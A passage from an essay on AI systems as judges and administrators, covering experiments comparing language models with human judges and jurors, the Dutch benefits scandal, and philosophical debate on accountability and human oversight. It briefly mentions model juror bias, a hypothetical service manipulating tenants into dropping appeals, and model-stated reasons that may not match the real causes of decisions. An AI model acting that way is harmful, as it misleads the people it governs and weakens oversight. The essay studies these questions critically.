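| Unsympathetic | conviction | 96% | 92% | 100% |
| Unsympathetic | reversal | 72% | 61% | 88% |

Precedent influenced GPT-4o and the students, and the defendant's character made no significant difference to either. The judges, however, upheld the unsympathetic defendant's conviction 93 per cent of the time and the sympathetic defendant's 56 per cent of the time, and precedent had no reliable effect on them. None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons.

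Posner and Saran call GPT-4o's approach formalism, which means deciding a case by the applicable rule and precedent alone. The label fits only loosely, because the model upheld about three-quarters of the convictions even when the precedent supported reversal. Appeal courts uphold most decisions, and the model may have learned to do the same from its training texts. Its decisions also varied by chance, and 24 of the 100 trials came out differently when Posner and Saran later repeated them with the same settings.

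The judges' side of the contrast is also weakly supported. Most of the sympathy effect comes from ten judges who had the sympathetic defendant and the precedent against him, six of whom reversed his conviction. When the precedent was in his favour, five of six judges upheld the conviction. Judges who simply followed their sympathies would hardly treat him more harshly when the law was on his side, so some of this pattern is probably noise.

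Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, because real judges often do. It still treated the two men about the same, and in its explanations it tended to acknowledge the reconciliation work and then dismiss it. It also stopped responding to precedent. In another test, they asked it to apply legal realism, the view that morality and policy shape judges' decisions. It upheld the sympathetic man's conviction every time and used policy arguments to defend the rule. The defendant's character mattered only when GPT-4o assessed the trial court's ruling as a legal scholar. Even then, the effect was in the wrong direction, since it agreed with the sympathetic man's conviction more often than with the other man's.

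Newer models were less uniform. In 12 of 14 further runs, a model's decisions were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Llama 4 Scout favoured the sympathetic man at both of the randomness settings tested, and GPT-4.1 did so at one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was harsher on him at one setting, and his character made no difference to Gemini 3 Pro's decisions at either. All four models read the complete documents, whereas GPT-4o could fit only summaries of the trial judgment and the precedent. Posner and Saran suspect that the summaries removed subtle cues about character, but a difference between the models seems a more likely explanation, because those cues were in the agreed facts and the lawyers' briefs, which GPT-4o read in full.

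Posner and Saran argue that GPT-4o must be a worse judge than the professionals, since it decided like students and few people would want students as judges. That doesn't follow, because students may be right to ignore a defendant's later good works, even though they lack experience. A better reason for concern is that a formalist might keep applying a rule when the result is terrible. We can't learn much about that from the experiment, because neither outcome of the appeal was obviously unjust.

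### A car accident

In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, a more ordinary case that Daniel Klerman and Spamann had already given to 61 federal judges. A passenger suffers gruesome injuries in a car accident, and a court values her pain and other non-economic losses at $750,000. Kansas law would cap damages for these losses at $250,000, Nebraska law has no cap, and the judge has to decide which state's law applies.

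A court in Wyoming must use the law of the state where the accident happened. A court in South Dakota must use the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to be the state where both parties lived. They varied the court, the place of the accident and which party was more likeable. A party might be a paramedic, for example, or a drug dealer.

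GPT-5 followed the law, as the experimenters understood it, in all 200 trials, while the judges did so in 32 of 61 cases (52 per cent). Sympathy did not affect the decisions of either. The judges applied the cap in 10 of 30 cases when the driver was more likeable and in 9 of 31 when the passenger was.

These judges departed from the law about half the time, but they did not favour the likeable party. The law seems to have had almost no effect on their decisions, since they awarded uncapped damages in 70 per cent of the cases where it called for them and in 68 per cent of the cases where it called for the cap. It is therefore too simple to say that judges decide by sympathy while machines follow rules.

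One possible reason is that they thought the cap unjust, though Posner and Saran concede that the sample is too small to be sure. Many judges also made a plain mistake. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota rulings that went against the expected answer, the judge considered where the parties lived after one of them had moved, instead of where they lived at the time of the accident. Some of the remaining rulings may not have been wrong, because South Dakota's standard is open-ended and arguably allows a judge to give more weight to the place of the accident.

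If the judges were avoiding the cap to do justice, they weren't practicing equity in Aristotle's sense, which corrects a law where legislators overlooked something. Legislators who cap damages know that some badly injured people will get less than their losses. Avoiding the cap also left the outcome to chance, because a passenger gained or lost $500,000 depending on which judge she got.

Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score, while Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 followed the law only half the time. Sympathy had no effect on any of the eight models, but two Llama models avoided the cap much as the judges did. Language models are evidently not all formalist, although the most advanced ones in this test were the strictest. In a lecture described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner offered the explanation that models learn the "official story"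 of law from judges' published reasons, which leave out much of what actually influenced their decisions.

### Simulated jurors and remorse

Models react more to a defendant's words when deciding whether he is guilty. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, had 20 models play jurors of varied backgrounds and politics in 500 invented criminal cases, collecting 432,000 decisions. The jurors decided each case both with and without a statement in which the defendant justified himself, appealed for sympathy or expressed remorse. Wu scored verdicts from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the most serious crime.

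Depending on the model, the statement left between 68 and 86 per cent of verdicts unchanged. On average, it made five models more lenient and fifteen harsher, but by less than 0.6 points in each. Expressing remorse helped the defendant with DeepSeek-V4, for example, and hurt him with Grok and a few GPT models, whose jurors sometimes treated an apology as a confession. Half of the models showed no clear effect. There is some reason to treat remorse as evidence of guilt, since guilty people have more to regret, but an innocent person may also be sorry that someone died.

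A match between the simulated juror's politics and the defendant's background mattered more than remorse or emotional appeal. One response gave this reason: "As a father and small-business owner I trust the defendant". Wu had told the models to play these characters, so the finding may reflect how models portray partisan jurors rather than how they would judge without a role.

But models can have biases even without being given a political character. NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors* describes a study by Pekka Santtila in which GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet acted as jurors in sexual assault cases. They were more consistent than human jurors and needed more persuasion to convict. Like the human jurors, however, they judged white defendants more harshly and were more inclined to think the defendant guilty when the victim had reported the assault sooner. Consistency makes such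 a bias easier for testers to find, but until they find it, every defendant will face jurors that have it.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

A harsh rule can ruin people when officials apply it strictly. From about 2005, the Dutch tax authority ordered thousands of parents to repay childcare benefits because of small errors in their paperwork. A parent who had not paid a few hundred euros of her own share of the childcare costs might have to return a whole year's benefit, which could be more than €10,000. Many families fell into financial ruin, marriages broke up, and authorities took children into care. For several years a computer model helped choose which claims to check, and one of its risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

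Danielsen and Roeser (2025), in *Why emotions and works of art are pertinent...*, see the scandal as a warning about making decisions without compassion. They think a compassionate perspective could have alerted people to the injustice. They build on Nussbaum's view that emotions are judgments about what matters to a person's life, and add that human values grow out of bodily and social needs. Because AI systems have no such needs, Danielsen and Roeser think these systems can't reason from human values.

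It might have, but many of the people involved were capable of compassion, including the officials who reviewed the claims the model selected and the judges who heard the appeals. Moral emotion also helped cause the harm. In 2013 the Dutch public learned that criminal gangs had been bringing people from Bulgaria to claim benefits fraudulently, and indignant politicians demanded tougher enforcement. Danielsen and Roeser acknowledge that emotions can carry prejudice and sensibly ask people to examine their emotions critically, but angry people seldom do.

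Compassionate officials also had little power to help. The authority read the law as requiring full repayment, and the law had no hardship clause that would have let officials make exceptions. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, warned in a memo that it had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her superiors didn't follow her advice.

The appeal system could have stopped the damage much earlier. For years the Council of State, the highest court for these cases, accepted that even a small error could cost parents the entire benefit. In October 2019, although the relevant law hadn't changed, it ruled that the authority could weigh the consequences for parents and reclaim less. A formalist AI that followed the court's earlier rulings would probably have done the same harm faster, and its makers could have defended it on the grounds that it always complied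 with the law.

### Substitutes for mercy

In 2020 the Dutch parliament added a hardship clause to the benefits law, letting officials depart from a rule when the result would be grossly unfair. Such a clause may suit a formalist AI better than a general request for sympathy, because it makes hardship part of the law. GPT-4o ignored the defendant's character even after reading that real judges often consider it, but it hadn't been told that the law required it to consider character. A model might give hardship more weight if a statute required it. Still, GPT-5 treated South Dakota's open-ended standard as if it had only one answer, and it might similarly reduce "grossly unfair" to the few situations that appear in past rulings. The tenant in hiding also has to know that the clause exists, but she has received only a notice that her form is incomplete.

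A list of mitigating factors is more definite. The deposit service could extend its deadlines by a month for anyone with a serious illness or a recent bereavement, and halve the fine for a landlord who confesses before an investigation. Everyone in the same circumstances would get the same allowance, however movingly they wrote, and testers could easily check that the service grants it. But the list would leave out circumstances its writers didn't foresee, such as a tenant being afraid to give her address. Adding "or any other exceptional circumstance" would turn the list into a hardship clause.

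Designers could also give the service a duty to flag unjust results. It would apply the rule as written, then assess separately whether the people who wrote the rule would have wanted this outcome. If that was doubtful, it would withhold the ruling and report the case. The service couldn't quietly make exceptions in someone's favour, and it might catch hardships that aren't on any list. If the tenant had attached a letter that mentioned a women's refuge, a capable language model could well recognise its relevance. But if the file contains only a blank box, the model has little evidence to use. Palmen's memo shows that a warning achieves nothing if its recipients can ignore it, so somebody must have the power to change the result and a deadline for answering.

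That person would receive many false alarms. Suppose 50 of the service's 10,000 cases a year involve a hardship that no rule foresaw, and the service flags 80 per cent of those and 2 per cent of the others. The reviewer would receive 40 genuine cases and 199 false alarms. At half an hour per case, the reviews would take about 120 hours a year, which an office can easily spare. The greater danger is that a reviewer who finds nothing wrong in five cases out of six will start approving them without reading closely.

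The other ten genuine cases would go unflagged. An audit of 400 random rulings measures common errors well, but on average it would find fewer than one of these ten. Reviewers would do better to look where people in trouble are likely to drop out, for instance by phoning everyone whose form the service has rejected as incomplete.

Referral also brings back the weaknesses of human judges. A reviewer may prefer the tenant with the sadder letter, or be in a bad mood. Two reviewers could decide each case separately, without seeing names or photographs. They could publish their reasons for every exception so that the next person in the same position is treated the same way. Once they have made an exception for one tenant in hiding, the service should stop sending any tenant's address to the landlord, which would also protect tenants who never asked for help.

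None of this helps if a hardship isn't in the file and nobody mentions it. A clerk at a counter might see that the tenant was frightened and ask her what was wrong. Compassion prompts the clerk to look for information that nobody has supplied, which a list of factors can't do. The service could partly make up for its lack of compassion by asking people why they left a box blank before it rejects their forms, and by offering them a person to talk to. The tenant would still have to trust the service with her answer, and she has already seen that it sends what she writes to her landlord.

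## Answering to the people who are governed

Suppose the deposit service returns the £900 to the tenant in hiding and stops sending tenants' addresses to landlords. She may still be angry that the old rule put people like her in danger, and want whoever was responsible to hear her complaint and admit that she deserved better. A clerk who had written the rule could do that, but many philosophers doubt that software could, however good its rulings are. If they are right, people who live under an AI decision-maker lack this kind of acknowledgment, and neither an error log nor a hardship clause can provide it.

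### Resentment as a demand

Strawson points out in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962) that people care a great deal about the attitudes behind others' actions. If a man treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he did it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Strawson concludes that resentment expresses a demand for some degree of goodwill. People who feel indignation make that demand on someone else's behalf, and people who feel guilty accept that they have failed to meet it.

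If the clerk couldn't have known that a landlord might employ a tenant's violent former partner, she has an excuse. The tenant may stop resenting her but will still expect goodwill from her in future. With a small child or someone who has severe delusions, we don't demand goodwill at all. We see the person as someone to manage, treat, train or avoid, which Strawson calls the objective attitude. It leaves room for fear, pity and some kinds of love, but not for resentment or forgiveness. Strawson thinks we can bargain with such a person but can't really reason with him. In ordinary life people mostly take the participant attitude, in which they expect goodwill from one another and react when they don't get it.

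Strawson thinks we also tend to take the objective attitude towards anyone who is completely incapable of guilt and remorse. To that extent, we no longer see them as a member of the moral community.

The philosopher Stephen Darwall developed this idea in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). In one of his examples, which Miller discusses in *"Freedom and Resentment" and Consequentialism*, someone is standing on your foot. Your pain gives everyone the same reason to get him off it, though he can do so most easily. When you demand that he move, you give him another reason, which depends on your authority to make the demand. You also assume that he can recognise that authority and hold himself to it, rather than moving only out of fear. Blame involves the same assumption, so it makes little sense to blame something that can't recognise a demand.

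### The strongest form of the argument

Strawson and Darwall wrote about people, but their ideas support a serious argument against unfeeling AI decision-makers.

1. People should be able to hold whoever governs them to account, which includes demanding proper regard as well as correct results.
2. They can make that demand only of an agent that can recognise it and hold itself to it.
3. An agent can hold itself to a demand only if it can feel guilty about failing to meet it.
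4. An AI that feels nothing can't feel guilty.
5. So the people it governs can report its mistakes, adjust it or switch it off, but they can't hold it to account.

This would be true even if the service never made a wrong ruling, so better engineering is no answer to it.

An AI without resentment or gratitude might, in turn, take the objective attitude towards everyone it governs. Strawson had a similar worry about proposals to treat all offenders as problems of social control. He noticed that only "the powerful, the authorities" could carry them out, and that this treatment might spread from offenders to everybody else. Suppose the deposit service learns that tenants tend to drop their appeals if they get a sympathetic message on a Friday evening. If it starts sending such messages, it is managing the tenants instead of giving them reasons they could dispute. That is disrespectful even to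 a tenant who would have lost the appeal. But human officials manipulate people too, and a regulator could ban the messages without giving the service a capacity for resentment.

Step 3 is the most doubtful. Strawson himself denies that people always feel "remorseful pangs" when they accept punishment as just. An experienced official may stay calm as she reads a complaint, sees that it is right and changes what she does. A defender of the argument could reply that she can do this only because she is capable of guilt. Philosophers of AI disagree about whether that is true of every possible agent.

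### Whether an agent must feel to be accountable

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that a decision-maker must be able to feel in order to respond to people's reasons. She imagines beings that give to charity, insult people and protect the weak just as we do, but feel nothing. If you told one of them that it was hurting your foot, it would move, but Véliz doubts that it would be responding to your reason, because it wouldn't know what pain is. She argues that an unfeeling AI's values could only be items on a list, each perhaps with a number for its importance. A programmer might tell the AI not to make people cry, as a rough substitute for not making them suffer, and then have to add an exception for vaccinating children.

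Some of Véliz's argument is now out of date. Current language models don't need a special exception to recognize why a crying child should still get a vaccine. They also refuse some tasks on moral grounds, as Claude did when asked to make a gambling game more engaging for poor young players, although Véliz wrote that algorithms can't assess the purpose they serve. She could reply that this is only imitation. Her main claim, that moral understanding requires experience, doesn't depend on what models could do in 2021.

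Véliz allows that a woman who has never given birth can understand labour pain, because she has felt other pains. People born unable to feel physical pain can also learn to take it seriously in others. They have other unpleasant feelings, so they don't refute Véliz, but they show how different the relevant experience can be from physical pain. It seems that an agent with no unpleasant feelings at all could still learn that pain matters to other people from what they say and do.

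Smith and Vickers (2021), in *Statistically responsible artificial intelligences*, reach a similar conclusion from Strawson's theory. They think a responsible agent must be able to have reactive attitudes, understand other people's reactive attitudes as demands, and respond to those demands. An AI that only behaved like a person would not qualify, but one with an inner life and the right emotions might. They base these requirements on the capacities that members of the moral community ordinarily have, and exclude psychopaths for lacking empathy.

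But courts hold psychopaths responsible. A psychopathic landlord can understand an order to repay £900, and the tenant can enforce it whether or not he cares about her. She may never get the recognition she wants from him, but she gets reasons, a remedy and a public finding that he wronged her. Even if Smith and Vickers are right about who can belong to the moral community, an agent outside it could still face a good deal of accountability.

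Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) give a different reason for denying that current AI has moral agency. They say current systems work within pre-programmed objectives and can't reflect critically on themselves, though they don't rule out future systems that could. That description fits a chess program better than a language model that can criticise its instructions, but it is unclear how much of that criticism is the model's own.

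Antill (2024), in *Robots and reactive attitudes*, defends the opposite view, that a sufficiently sophisticated AI could be an appropriate object of reactive attitudes such as love even if it weren't conscious. But being an appropriate object of love does little to show that an AI can be held accountable, since parents love babies, whom nobody could blame. Resentment is a better test. If the service knew that an address could endanger a tenant and gave the danger no weight, she could resent that disregard, which would be a real feature of how the service makes decisions, without supposing that it felt contempt for her.

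Semler (2025) gives the fullest reply to Véliz in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, arguing that an agent could act, have moral concepts, and understand and respond to moral reasons without any conscious experience. Someone who packs her passport for Zurich relies on the belief that Switzerland is a country, though having that belief doesn't feel like anything. Likewise, a teacher can want a marker without feeling a craving for it. Semler doesn't claim that any existing system is such an agent.

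The marker is an easy case because the teacher wants it only for the lesson. Véliz would ask why the lesson, or anything else, should matter to an agent that feels nothing. Semler answers that a desire is whatever combines with beliefs to produce action, whether or not it involves a feeling. This seems right about what makes an agent act, but it's less clear whether it captures what the tenant wants from an apology. Step 3 is therefore neither proven nor refuted, and a public body shouldn't stake its accountability on either side being right.

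### Decisions that call for a person

In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), Semler argues that we should sometimes insist on a conscious decision-maker, even if an AI would be equally competent. We don't usually mind which of two equally good doctors we get. But a person, unlike an unfeeling AI, has feelings and can be wronged, and Semler thinks these differences matter in decisions that involve relationships or some forms of responsibility.

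In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho gives an example of how relationships could matter. Jane falls on the stairs, and Charlie, a stranger, sees that she is in pain. Ho argues that Charlie has a reason to show concern simply because he and Jane are both people who expect goodwill from each other. Charlie might offer a hand even after she has waved him away. A robot without feelings or a self would lack this reason, so it would have less justification for helping people against their wishes. Similarly, a neighbour might keep urging a tenant not to give up a good claim, but repeated calls from the deposit service could feel like harassment.

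This is plausible, but it affects few rulings. The landlord owes the tenant £900 because of what happened to the carpet, no matter who reads the inventory, and a good judge already sets aside the reasons she would have as a friend. Ho's view that robots are less suited to blaming people has wider consequences. A criminal court not only sets a sentence but also condemns the offender on behalf of a community that includes him and his victim, and the judge could be tried under the same law. An AI that can predict the right sentence could still be a strange choice to deliver that condemnation.

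In the competition essay *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers*, Alrawashdeh (2023) would instead let computers apply rules but not make them. Her example is a nurse who follows hospital guidelines and puts a young woman with chest pain near the back of the queue, where the woman has a heart attack. If the guidelines were bad, the people who wrote them are to blame, not the nurse. On this view, the deposit service could check whether a form was complete, but people would have to decide whether landlords should see tenants' addresses.

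The rule is useful, though applying a law can also change that law. Alrawashdeh counts judges among those who apply rules, yet the Dutch Council of State greatly reduced what parents had to repay in the benefits scandal by reading the same statute differently. Software that decides what "fair wear and tear" means in 10,000 deposit cases is also making policy. Officials should therefore review the software's general interpretations and publicly adopt or reject them.

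Together, these arguments support reserving a decision for people when it condemns someone, ends or remakes a close relationship, or sets the rules for everybody else. Criminal convictions, pardons and the removal of children from their parents are good candidates. A ruling on a tenant's deposit usually isn't one, as long as the tenant can complain to a person who has the power to act.

Insisting on a human decision-maker can also do harm. If people wrongly removed a child in 8 per cent of 1,000 cases and an AI did so in 3 per cent, a rule that only people may decide would mean 50 more families broken up by mistake. Those families could reasonably prefer a correct decision from a machine. If the AI checked every decision and a second official reconsidered any disagreement, many of these mistakes would be avoided, and a person would still make the decision and face the parents.

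### How people react to machine decisions

In nine studies published in 2018, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked the idea of machines making moral decisions in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the results were good. Participants thought machines could neither fully think nor feel, which helped explain their aversion. They minded less if the machine only gave advice. The studies predate today's language models, so the aversion may be stronger or weaker now.

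People also expect machines to make fewer mistakes than human experts. *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* (Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff, 2023) describes a representative German survey on predictions of loan defaults and repeat offending. Respondents thought human experts were wrong 20 to 30 per cent of the time, which is probably an underestimate, but wanted machines to be wrong less than 10 per cent of the time.

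It is therefore surprising that people feel less outrage when a machine discriminates than when a person does. Bigman and colleagues found this in eight studies of sex discrimination in hiring, published in 2023, and traced it to the belief that an algorithm isn't prejudiced. Participants were also less inclined to hold the company responsible when an algorithm had discriminated. Strawson's account would lead us to expect this, since people react to ill will and software seems to have none. But a woman is just as badly off when a program rejects her for her sex as when a person does, and the company may have been careless in choosing the program. If the deposit service treated one group of tenants worse, weaker outrage could mean fewer complaints and a longer wait for a correction.

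According to Bonnefon and colleagues, some groups that expect discrimination from people are the least averse to decisions by machines. It may be sensible for them to take a chance on a program, but they still need someone to check whether it treats them fairly, because a single applicant can rarely tell from her own rejection that the program is biased.

### The wish to punish

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap". When a robot does serious harm, people look for someone who deserves punishment. The robot is not an appropriate target, and its makers may not be guilty enough, particularly if they couldn't have foreseen what it would do. Danaher feared that the public would find a scapegoat or lose confidence in the law.

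People seem to want to punish machines even though they doubt it works. *Till I can get my satisfaction* (Ungless, Horne and Ross, 2025) cites research by Lima and colleagues in which participants held AI systems moderately responsible for harm and said they wanted to punish them. They mostly refused to grant the systems any property or independence that a court could take away. They didn't expect punishment to deter an AI or give it what it deserved, though they thought it might reform one. In an older experiment by Ferdig and Mishra, people gave up some of their own money to reduce the reward of a computer that had cheated them, and later recognised that money meant nothing to it.

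Tollon (2022), in *Responsibility gaps and the reactive attitudes*, thinks we are right to take the objective attitude towards AI, and that doing so leaves human responsibility intact. He accepts that people may still be left unsatisfied. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a lorry driver kills a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but we expect him to feel terrible and perhaps to try to console the family. If the lorry were driverless, the family might have nobody to expect this from, even if everyone involved had behaved well and the insurer had paid promptly.

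Ungless and colleagues discuss a proposal to designate a person who will bear legal liability for an AI's crimes. They also cite an objection by the legal scholar Christina Mulligan, who argues that victims can't simply choose to be satisfied by the punishment of someone other than the apparent culprit. She may be right about some victims. But it would be wrong to punish an innocent official just to make them feel better, and a theatrical punishment of the software might distract them from a company that was at fault. Véliz worries that blaming algorithms lets their makers avoid responsibility. Employers have always been able to avoid it by blaming junior staff, who do have feelings, so her worry would apply to a conscious AI too. That makes it stronger than her argument about consciousness.

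### Acceptance and legitimacy

People may welcome AI in a more limited role. Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues (2026), in *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?*, asked people about companies where either an AI or a person checked compliance with ethical rules, such as a ban on forced labour. In the first of five studies, people were slightly more willing to buy trainers from the company with the AI (4.88 versus 4.53 on a seven-point scale). In another, about a bank, the AI had a bigger advantage, and participants were less inclined to suspect it of ulterior motives.

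The researchers tested that explanation by telling some participants that the checker had previously put profit before ethics, which they expected to remove the AI's advantage. Willingness to buy fell by about 1.3 points whether the checker was an AI or a person, and the AI stayed about 0.3 points ahead. A lack of ulterior motives may still be part of the explanation, but this experiment didn't confirm it.

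In the last study, participants compared an AI and a person on a scale from 0 (strongest preference for the person) to 100 (strongest preference for the AI). The average was 46.9 for applying existing rules and 34.5 for deciding what the rules should be. Participants were more comfortable with an AI that applied rules than with one that made them, which fits Alrawashdeh's proposal, but on average they leaned towards the person in both roles.

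Nyilasy and colleagues stretch the idea of legitimacy when they treat such reactions as judgments about it, because a shopper who buys trainers isn't subject to the inspector's authority. The factory's workers and suppliers are, but nobody asked them. Even their approval wouldn't settle whether the inspector is legitimate. An institution is legitimate if it has a right to make decisions that bind people, and people can accept a decision-maker without that right because they are badly informed or have no alternative. They can also reject one that has lawful authority, gives reasons and corrects its errors.

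Surveys are still useful, because a public body should find out whether tenants distrust the service or trust it too much. Many tenants who distrust it won't appeal or explain why they left a box blank, and those who trust it too much may not notice that it treats them unfairly. But a favourable survey can't replace letting tenants challenge the body's decisions.

### Reasons, appeals and hearings

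The tenant can challenge a decision only if she knows the grounds for it. In 2013 a Wisconsin judge sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing, among other things, a risk score from a program called COMPAS. Its maker kept the formula secret, so Loomis couldn't find out how the program had weighed the facts about him. The state's Supreme Court upheld the sentence in 2016, partly because the score hadn't been decisive, but it required courts to attach warnings to such scores. The warnings caution judges but don't show defendants how their scores were calculated, so they don't give defendants grounds to dispute them.

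Reasons from a language model are easier to read but may not describe what caused its decision, as the steering experiments with Claude showed. Judges' written reasons have the same weakness. But the tenant only needs reasons that would justify the ruling if they were true, not a complete account of what went on inside the model. If the reason given is "the stain isn't in the photograph from 3 March", she can show that the photograph is of another flat. The service should have to withdraw any ruling whose stated reasons turn out to be false, even if it can offer new ones afterwards. It could then decide again and give her another chance to answer.

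She also needs someone to appeal to. If the appeal goes to another copy of the same model, it may well repeat the mistake. A different model would help with factual errors, but only a person with authority over the service could accept a complaint that its rule was unjust and change the rule. Appeals are also a poor way to find group discrimination, because each one concerns a single case. Bonnefon and colleagues describe an analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica, which found about as many mistakes for Black defendants as for white ones, but the mistakes for Black defendants were more often to their disadvantage. Loomis could not have found this pattern from his own file.

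Public hearings can meet some of the need that an appeal leaves unmet. After the Horizon scandal, in which prosecutors relied on faulty accounting software, a public inquiry spent weeks in 2022 listening to former sub-postmasters describe what the accusations had done to them. In May 2024 the inquiry's lawyers questioned Paula Vennells, who had run the Post Office, for three days. Alrawashdeh writes that it can be empowering for a victim to look a wrongdoer in the eye and say "you have wronged me". The hearings came close to that, and they produced evidence that no single appeal would have. But they came far too late, more than twenty years after the prosecutions began. The deposit service could hold a yearly hearing where tenants and landlords question the people who run it.

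### The official who signs

Putting an official's name on every ruling is the simplest way to keep a human answerable, but it gives tenants very little extra protection if the official doesn't have time to check each one. Suppose one official has to approve all 10,000 of the service's rulings in a year. With 1,600 working hours, she has less than ten minutes for each. If 300 are wrong and she notices one in ten of those, she will sign 270 wrong rulings, and the operator will be able to blame her for them. Reading each file properly for half an hour would take 5,000 hours, which is more than three officials work in a year.

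The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Vasquez bore some of the blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but Uber had designed a job in which someone had to watch a car drive itself for hours and react within seconds.

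The way the public assigns blame may make this problem worse. Bonnefon and colleagues report that when a self-driving car crashes on its own, people blame it more than they would blame a human driver for a similar crash. When a car and its driver both fail to prevent a crash, people mostly blame the driver. Nearly all this evidence is about driving, but if people assign blame the same way in offices, an operator could protect its reputation by adding a powerless human.

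Lawmakers can decide that a person's signature is not enough to make a decision human. In 2023 the European Union's Court of Justice considered a German credit agency whose automated scores helped banks choose borrowers. It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on the score, so the rules on such decisions apply to the agency. A similar test for the deposit service would cover how often its official overrules it, how long she spends on each case and what happens to her if she disagrees too often.

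It makes more sense for her to answer for the system than for each ruling. She would approve its rules, publish the results of its audits, attend the hearings and explain what she had done about the 300 errors. She could lose her job for ignoring a pattern of mistakes, but not for missing one bad photograph among thousands. The operator would still have to pay for the errors, so it couldn't escape responsibility by dismissing her.

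This arrangement doesn't require the service to feel guilty, and it gives the tenant someone who can recognise her demand. The tenant might not be satisfied, particularly if the official took the job after the rule about addresses had already done harm. The official can still answer for what happens next, but only while she understands the service well enough to judge it and has the authority to switch it off. If the people in charge handed that authority to the AI as well, the tenant would have only the AI to hold to account, and it would then matter a great deal whether Véliz or Semler was right.
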